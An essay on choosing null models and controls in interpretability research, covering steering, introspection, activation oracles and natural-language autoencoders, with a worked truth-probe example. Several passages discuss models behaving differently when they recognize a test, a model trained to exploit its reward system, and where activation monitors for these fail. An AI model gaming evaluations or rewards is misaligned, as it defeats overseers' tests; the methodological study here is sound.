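Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. In 2025 Anthropic used it to suppress test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, work that the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes as influential. If a model behaves worse after steering, it may have been behaving well only because it recognized a test, or the steering may have damaged whatever made it behave well. A control vector should therefore disturb the model as much as the steering vector does, without affecting test awareness.

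Such a vector must have the same length as the original and be added at the same layer, because the length of activations varies between layers. Suppose activations have length 10 at layer 5 and 100 at layer 30. Adding a vector of length 20 would overwhelm the activations at layer 5 but barely change those at layer 30. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) measures the median length of activations at the chosen layer on ordinary sentences and scales every vector to a multiple of it, so a strength of 4 always means four times that median.

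A random vector of the right size at the right layer is still a weak control, because the later layers may respond to only a small part of it. Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions and its later layers respond to 100 of them. On average, a random vector has 100/4,096 of its squared length in those 100 dimensions, so the part the later layers respond to is √(100/4,096), or about 16 per cent, of the vector's full length. A vector for a real concept might lie entirely within those dimensions, which would make that part about six times as long. A vector for a real but unrelated concept, such as formality or French cooking, is therefore a better control.

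In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Opus 4.6 with a vector applied at every layer. They computed the vector by subtracting the activations on a control prompt from those on a matched prompt stating that the model was being tested. They measured test awareness with a tool that translates activations into text. At a tenth of the typical activation length, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered measured awareness in all six evaluations.

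Reversing the sign of the steering vector helps rule out general damage, which would probably push the measure the same way whether the vector was added or subtracted. But an unrelated vector could also have opposite effects when added and subtracted. All six evaluations used the same vectors, so they aren't six independent tests of whether those vectors differ from unrelated ones. The reported comparison is only with an unsteered model, whereas steering with several unrelated concepts would give a null distribution.

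Another of their experiments did include a random vector. Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number, but its system prompt contained a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the tool's description of one activation to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and turned the edit into a steering vector. The vector produced odd answers more often than a random vector did. A stricter null would be a vector made from an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the description.

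### Can models notice an injected concept?

In introspection experiments, researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations and test whether the model detects it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, the vector for a word is its average activation in the sentence "Here is a word: …" minus the average for 99 other words.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models to report where in a prompt a concept had been injected. As a control, it ran 180,000 trials per model with random vectors of the same length in place of the concepts. Accuracy with these vectors was 0.84 per cent for Qwen3-4B, 6.71 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and zero for Gemma 3 12B, far below the accuracy with real concepts. The models also reported a position no more often with random vectors than with no injection.

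This rules out the idea that models detect any large disturbance, but they may still detect an out-of-place concept the same way they would detect an out-of-place word. Writing the word for the concept at the same position would show how much of the ability is ordinary reading.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. Injecting a concept raised the probability of answering "yes" to questions about the injection by up to 39.1 percentage points. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, and the injection barely changed answers to questions whose answer is obviously yes or no. But on factual questions that the model often gets wrong, the same injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, this increase was larger than the increase on questions about the injection.

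If random noise had been the only control, the effect would have looked almost entirely specific to introspection. Results on the difficult questions suggest that some of the effect comes from the injection pushing an uncertain model towards "yes". The paper acknowledges that its controls can't definitively establish introspection.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 50 concept vectors in its experiments, including those testing whether a model can deliberately think about a concept while writing something else. It set its reference level using vectors for control words, computed in the same way. These are a stronger null than random directions because they also come from real words and share any quirks of the method.

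### Does a translation reveal more than the text?

Several tools use a language model to describe another model's activations in words. The activations come from a text that the researcher already has, so the natural null is a system that reads only that text. If this system does as well as the tool, the tool hasn't revealed anything about the model's internal state.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on six kinds of factual question used in earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model's prompt without further training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. The null was the same kind of model given the original text instead of activations.

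| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither tool beat the text-only model on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. These answers were usually about as accurate as LIT's, so a tool could score well just by recovering the text.

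To test whether the tools could do more, the researchers trained a target model on facts about imaginary people, with invented countries and foods that no other model could have learned. The target learned these facts, but both tools scored zero on all six attributes.

They then taught the facts to the describing model as well. Averaged over the six attributes, LIT scored 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35. When only the describing model had learned the facts, LIT scored 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. The tools did no worse without the target's knowledge, which suggests that the answers came from the describing model's own knowledge.

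However, these tests may have had little power. When both models had learned the facts, an ordinary probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, while guessing among ten or fewer options would score at least 0.10. The activations may not have contained the facts in an easily readable form, in which case no tool could have done well.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on a much wider range of questions about activations and reported that these oracles match or beat other methods on auditing benchmarks. According to the abstract, the oracles can recover biographical facts and harmful tendencies that a model acquired in fine-tuning, even though they don't appear in the input text. A text-only system without this information could not do this.

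*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested the released oracles on safety questions. In about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples, the oracle had to produce words near an activation, so it may answer other questions by reconstructing nearby text, a problem known as text inversion. The post therefore looked for cases where the text was the same but the model's state should differ.

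It used problems with all the necessary information and versions with some of it missing, then collected 54 phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the model's reasoning on both. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. It also reported that information was missing 59 per cent of the time when nothing was.

In another test, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 per cent of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5 per cent remained after excluding cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. On topics that Chinese models censor, an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation did about as well as the oracle. The oracle sometimes did better without activations than with them, because its training had partly undone the censorship.

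Some of the evidence is too thin to support a negative conclusion. In a test of whether the user's opinion had influenced the model, the oracle had an AUROC of 0.60, but with only ten cases of each kind, the standard error at chance is about 0.13. The oracle also had successes, such as detecting that a model had been weakly steered towards talking like a pirate before a language model reading the output could. Testing the oracle on other steering vectors of the same size would show whether it had distinguished the concept or only detected a disturbance.

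*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) changed the training and introduced a set of tests that accounts for text inversion. The new oracles were much easier to use but only marginally more capable.

Text inversion can explain even strong results on question answering. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model only to reconstruct the source text, without showing it the questions. The model scored 0.411 on question answering, compared with 0.516 for a tool trained on questions. Its score rose to about 0.61 after a second round of training that rewarded accurate reconstructions.

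The best evidence that such tools can do more than text inversion comes from *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It applied one tool to three models, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word, as they processed the same text. The tool gave a different answer for each model, which text inversion can't explain because the text was the same.

Oracles can also miss information that is present. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that were made from fine-tuned models and failed to report the concept each model had been trained on. A linear probe could still find the concept inside the oracle, and disabling some of the oracle's later layers made it report the concept again. The oracle was usually confident in its wrong answers, so an auditor could easily mistake its failure for evidence that the concept was absent.

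### Reading test awareness from activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in which one model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and uses no labels for what an activation means. The reconstructions explain 60 to 80 per cent of the activations' variance, but the descriptions often contain false details about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all their tests of whether descriptions become more informative.

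A good reconstruction also doesn't show that each statement in the description is accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examined an NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B by reversing one claim at a time and checking whether the reconstruction changed. It changed for only about 2 per cent of the prominent specific claims, although the full descriptions reconstructed the activations well above chance.

To measure test awareness in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also flagged 2 of the 50 real coding sessions they used as a control.

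That control is small for setting a threshold. With 2 flags in 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 14 per cent, and another set of 50 transcripts would need at least 8 flags for its rate to be significantly higher at the 5 per cent level. The rule also magnifies rare errors. If one description in 1,000 wrongly indicates a test, the rule wrongly flags 4.9 per cent of transcripts with 50 descriptions each (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

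Both flagged coding sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, so the subject of the text can trigger the measure even when nobody is testing the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that measured awareness is higher in evaluations than in real use, falls when prompts are rewritten to be more realistic, and responds to steering. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the more general objection that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same ways, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

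A useful text-only null would have a language model rate how much each of the same transcripts looks like a test. If its ratings predicted the NLA's flags, the flags might reflect only how the text looks. Prompts that look artificial but come from real users would more directly separate the text's appearance from the studied model's belief that it is being tested.

Another approach is to train a model whose test awareness is known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this and asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. It averaged the results over both orders of the two options, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last. Asking the oracle the same question about a copy of the model without this training would provide a null.

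Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an automated auditor investigating a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. The auditor could find the cause of the misbehavior without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had built the NLA from the misbehaving model, so the NLA may have described what its own weights contained, as Li and colleagues' tools did. Applying the same NLA to activations from an ordinary model would show how often it reports reward exploitation when there is none.

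Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include NLA checks for unspoken test awareness in their audits of models before release. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving workable, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor used as an additional alarm can justify a lower threshold, provided that its users don't relax their other safeguards because of it.

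## Matching the null to the claim

A null model that suits one claim can be too loose or too strict for another, so a researcher should settle the claim first. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on layer 16 of a language model to sort statements such as "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Chad" into true and false. On 1,000 new statements, half of them false, the probe is right 85 per cent of the time. The researcher wants to claim that the model represents "this statement is false".

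### Five steps for choosing a null

1. Write down the claim and its negation.
2. List the structure that is not in dispute.
3. Build a null model that preserves this structure and destroys the rest.
4. Check the test on cases with known answers.
5. Run every null case through the whole analysis.

Writing down a claim often shows that it contains several. For example, the claim may be that layer 16 contains information that separates true statements from false ones, that training put this information there, and that the layers computed it by relating "Lima" to "Peru" instead of carrying it over from the word embeddings. The negation of the last claim is that the embeddings alone would separate the statements equally well, which is specific enough to test.

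A claim also needs to specify whether it covers one trained network or a population of networks. Trott (2025) draws this distinction in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, and tracks attention heads that look at the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points. The heads appeared at about the same time in every network, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions varied more. A claim about when these heads form therefore generalizes better than a claim about which layer they are in.

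What both sides accept also depends on the claim. If the claim is about the layers, both sides can accept that training gave "Peru" and "Chad" useful embeddings, so the null model keeps the embeddings and randomizes the blocks above them. If the claim is that training produced the information, the embeddings are in dispute, so the null model has to remove them.

For the fourth step, Gotelli used artificial matrices. The researcher with the probe could train small networks on text about imaginary places. For some networks, the text would state that the city of Velm is in Oska. For the others, it would mention both names just as often but never in a sentence connecting them. This second group has no information about which statements are false, so a rejection there is a false positive. At the 5 per cent level, 40 such networks should produce about two rejections, and six or more would occur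 by chance only 1.4 per cent of the time. The researcher can use the first group to measure the test's power, provided those networks can answer questions about the facts in their training text.

The fifth step is to run the same search on each null case as on the real one. Suppose the researcher tried 20 probe settings and kept the one that scored best on the test statements. The researcher then tries the same 20 settings on each null case and keeps the best score, which raises the average score with shuffled labels from 50 to 52 per cent.

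### What 85 per cent is worth

The table continues the invented example, with 100 null cases for each null model.

| Comparison | Average accuracy | Gap to 85% | What the researcher may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 35 points | The probe does better than guessing |
| Shuffled labels | 52% | 33 points | Layer 16 contains information related to the labels |
| Random weights | 63% | 22 points | Training made this information easier for a linear probe to read |
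| Trained embeddings, random blocks | 74% | 11 points | Trained blocks leave more of it readable than random blocks do |

The trained network beats all 100 samples from each null model, so p is 1/101 for every null. Only the gaps between its score and the null scores show how much of its score has another explanation.

Even 11 points overstates what the trained layers add, because random blocks damage some of the information that passes through them, as they did with place names. A probe on the averaged embeddings alone reaches 79 per cent, so the trained layers add about 6 points. Assuming the two scores are independent, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 3 to 9 points.

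A better data set would help more here than another null model. A linear probe on averaged embeddings only adds up a score for each word, so it can't detect whether Lima is paired with Peru. Its 79 per cent accuracy must come from single words, perhaps because "Chad" occurs more often in the false statements. If every name occurred equally often in true and false statements, single words would have little predictive value.

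The researcher may conclude that the trained layers make truth easier to read in statements like these. The results don't show that the model uses this information, or that it represents falsehood rather than how unfamiliar a statement sounds.

Other claims need other null models. The table below assumes that the researcher has completed all five steps.

| Claim | Null model | Structure kept | What a rejection allows one to say |
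|---|---|---|---|
| A layer contains information about a property | Shuffle labels between independent groups of inputs | Network, activations, label frequencies | The activations and the property are related in these data |
| Training put it there | Draw new random weights | Architecture, tokenizer, inputs | Training raised the score |
| The layers add it | Keep trained embeddings and randomize the blocks, and also probe the embeddings alone | What training stored in the embeddings | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
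| The probe reads more than a known shortcut, such as position | Shuffle labels among inputs that share the shortcut | Everything the shortcut predicts | The activations contain information beyond the shortcut |
| Single neurons are meaningful units | Rotate the activations at random | Distances and angles between activations | The neuron axes matter |
| The model uses a feature | Remove other features of matched activity and size | The general damage that removal causes | This feature matters more than comparable ones |
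| A search found the circuit for a rule | Run the same search for meaningless rules | The trained network and the search | The search does better on this rule than on meaningless ones |
| A tool reveals the model's internal state | Give a second system only the text | Everything a reader could infer | The activations add something to the text |

### Several nulls, chosen in advance

EcoSim, a program for ecologists, offers the four statistics and nine null models from Gotelli's benchmark. In *Co-occurrence*, the help page for these tests, the developers "reject the 'one size fits all' mentality" and advise users to vary a null model's assumptions systematically, as an experimenter varies treatments. They include some inappropriate null models for this purpose. With only the random-weight null, the researcher in the example would know that training had helped but not that the embeddings alone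 could reach 79 per cent.

The developers also warn that so much freedom makes it easy for users to mislead themselves. If the 36 combinations were independent tests, there would be an 84 per cent chance that at least one would reject a true null at the 5 per cent level. The real figure is lower because the tests share the same data, but a researcher who picks the null after seeing the results can often get the answer they prefer. Sceptics can do this too, by adding structure to the null until it contains the mechanism and the result is no longer significant.

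When researchers test a claim against several nulls, the right significance level for each test depends on what counts as success. If the network must beat every null, each test can use the full 5 per cent level, because one failure is enough to block the claim. This requirement lowers power, because three independent tests that each detect a mechanism 80 per cent of the time will all detect it only 51 per cent of the time. If beating any one null would count as success, the researcher has to correct for the number of nulls.

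Testing many properties needs a correction as well, and the Bonferroni correction can be too strict for a first screening. Suppose five properties have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2. Bonferroni compares each with 0.05/5, or 0.01, and keeps two. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05, then keeps every property up to the last one that passes, which here is the fourth. Its guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related.

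Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses, null models and thresholds before seeing the results. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a test of a transcription tool, did this and also checked that its manipulation had taken place. Null models need the same check, because if a bug leaves the weights unchanged, the null networks are identical to the original and p is 1.

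Registered tests can also have unclear results, and recent studies have reported these. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) recorded a gain of 6.4 points as unclear because it fell below the registered bar of 8.25. In another registered test, it compared changing a digit with random disturbances. Swapping a word produced 89 per cent as much of the measured overlap as changing the digit, and adding noise produced 107 per cent, so the study classed the effect as generic. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) listed results that would count against its predictions, and two of the seven applicable results occurred. It also reserved three random seeds for replication and did not inspect the networks trained from them, so those networks can test a claim formed on the others.

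Researchers often think of a good control only after seeing the data, and they can still report it if they label it as a later addition. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) wrote decision rules for its follow-up analyses before running them and appended the outcomes without editing the rules. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) separated its registered predictions from controls added during revision. It also repeated its main measurements on a second data set and found that one result was specific to the first.

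### When the null is itself a theory

Some hypotheses are called null because they seem simple. Bausman and Halina (2018) call them pseudo-nulls in *Not Null Enough*. One example is Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory, which attributes how common each species is to chance births, deaths, migration and the formation of new species. Another is a hypothesis about why chimpanzees prefer to steal food that a competitor can't see. It holds that they follow rules about where others' eyes are pointing, rather than knowing what others see. Defenders of each hypothesis argue that everyone should accept it until somebody disproves it.

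Bausman and Halina reply that it takes an experiment to justify giving a statistical null the benefit of the doubt. The null represents disturbances that the experimenters randomized and whose size they measured. Failing to reject it usually means only that they didn't detect an effect. Neutral theory includes causal claims, so it needs evidence as much as its rivals do. A good fit is weak evidence for neutral theory, because other researchers built a model with strong competition-like selection that is mathematically equivalent to it.

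The truth probe has a similar pseudo-null, the hypothesis that the model only tracks how familiar a statement sounds. That hypothesis would not have become the default explanation if the probe had failed to beat the random networks. The objection doesn't count against using random weights or shuffled labels to measure what a probe can score without the mechanism. Bausman and Halina themselves suggest a random distribution of individuals as the proper statistical null for species data.

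Zhang (2020), in *The use and limitations of null-model-based hypothesis testing*, extends the criticism to such randomizations. One problem is familiar: rejecting the null leaves open causes other than competition. A match with the null also doesn't refute competition, because related species often spread equally well and so reach the same islands, which could cancel out the separation that competition causes.

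Zhang still thinks null models are useful for challenging the assumption that a pattern needs a special cause. The economist Thomas Schelling did this with a model of segregation. Even when residents wanted only a third of their neighbours to be like themselves, the simulated town became strongly segregated. The model shows that segregation alone is not proof of extreme intolerance, though it doesn't rule out racism in real towns.

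The problem of remaining causes applies fully to neural networks, since a result that beats random blocks could have causes other than a representation of falsehood. Zhang also objects that null models lack the controls of a proper experiment, but this objection is weaker for neural networks because researchers can retrain small networks with one thing changed.

### Large samples, direct rivals and early work

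With enough data, a researcher can reject almost any null that predicts an exact value. If a probe's true accuracy is 50.5 per cent, a test on 1,000 statements will probably miss the difference from the 50 per cent expected by chance, because the standard error is 1.6 points. With a million statements the standard error is 0.05 points, and the same trivial difference equals ten standard errors.

Researchers should therefore report the size of the gap and decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, as Patil and colleagues did for physics networks. EcoSim reports a standardized effect size, which is the observed value minus the null average, divided by the null's standard deviation. If the random networks have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 22-point gap gives an effect size of 22/2, or 11. Researchers should report the raw gap too, because a tiny gap gives a large standardized effect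 when the null cases hardly vary. Using more random networks doesn't exaggerate small effects, as using more statements can, because it makes the estimate of the variation between networks more precise without reducing the variation.

Another proposal is to skip the null and compare rival mechanisms directly. For the truth probe, the researcher could collect 200 statements on which truth and familiarity disagree, such as popular misconceptions and obscure facts. Suppose the probe should be right on 85 per cent of them if it reads truth and on 15 per cent if it reads familiarity. If it is right on 70 per cent, the data are about 10⁶⁰ times more likely under the truth account. But 70 per cent is six standard errors below 85, so the truth account is wrong too. Bausman and Halina likewise point out that statistical methods for choosing between models may select the best of several poor ones.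 Direct comparison is often more informative than a null model, but the researcher still has to check whether the favoured mechanism fits the data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts two kinds of work from its recommendations: early exploration that generates hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation. A researcher browsing SAE features for ideas doesn't need 100 random networks, but does need to test an idea before presenting it as a finding. Practical tools are not exempt, because a method that has found nothing can also score well on a benchmark of usefulness.

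### Many explanations can beat the same null

Rejecting a null model doesn't identify the mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can remain. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit on its own, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

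Starting from an algorithm didn't solve the problem. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues searched for only these two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the activations with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, counted as circuit readings, rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced that number, at least up to four gates.

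These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because a perfect circuit with a harmless extra connection counts as a separate circuit. But preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and the two algorithms have different intermediate steps. It is less clear how far the result extends to large models. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The whole network has at least that many only if its earlier layers contain a valid circuit too.

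A random-weight null can't distinguish between these explanations, because small random networks rarely compute XOR and all 85 circuits would beat them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that any explanation that lets someone predict or steer the network may be good enough if that is all they want. But the choice of explanation matters for a safety argument that a model lacks some ability because its algorithm lacks a step.

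*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as one of four ways an interpretability result can fail, and all four could apply to the truth probe.

| Failure | In the truth probe | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample of statements would give a different accuracy | Confidence intervals, repeated runs, corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best linear probe may fit the activations poorly | Reporting the remaining error, trying other kinds of probe |
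| Non-identifiability | A direction for truth and one for familiarity may score equally well | Data or interventions on which they differ |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher reports readable information as something the model uses | A null model that fits the claim |

Preferring simple explanations does not always resolve non-identifiability. In the earlier toy network, swapping nodes A and B changes nothing, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between the circuit with only A and the one with only B. Interventions settled the question there, but in larger networks researchers may not know which interventions would distinguish the candidates. In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

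Even a single search method may not return the same circuit twice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) reran circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of their data and also varied the settings. Small changes often produced very different circuits. They measured agreement between two circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the circuits. Two 100-edge circuits that share 60 edges score 60/140, or 0.43. They recommend reporting such scores routinely. Doing so would also make it harder to present only the circuit that did best against a null.

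### Proposals for auditing claims

Several proposals from 2026 would make these choices visible to readers. *Position* asks authors of causal claims for five things:

- Say in the abstract that the claim is causal.
- Name the strategy that connects the evidence to the cause.
- List its assumptions.
- Test at least one of them.
- Explain how the conclusion would change if they failed.

Its audit of ten papers found no section devoted to such assumptions, and five of the papers clearly used a score like faithfulness as a substitute. The sample was small and hand-picked. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, so it can't show what the full papers contained.

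In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, until a third found that both were partly right but had used methods that weren't comparable. Guidelines would develop gradually from experience on the platform, and auditors would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. One of their draft guidelines is to run a method on null baselines and check that its results get worse. They warn against treating any checklist as proof of quality.

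Readers can't tell from a paper alone whether its code does what the text describes. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and tests them on new data or models. They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them by AI agents. It found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had identified and 51 that they had missed. Agreement with the reviewers was above 80 per cent, but fell to about 45 per cent when the agent couldn't run the code.

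The evaluation can itself produce false positives, because the agent checked each item three times and failed it if any run failed. If each run independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a sound item, the item will fail 14 per cent of the time. The human reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, and only one was assigned to each piece of research.

The agent's checklist covers effect size and statistical significance. The truth probe would pass a significance check against shuffled labels, with p = 1/101, even if the paper claimed that the layers compute truth. An auditor therefore also needs to check whether the null model removes the mechanism named in the claim and keeps the other likely causes of the score.
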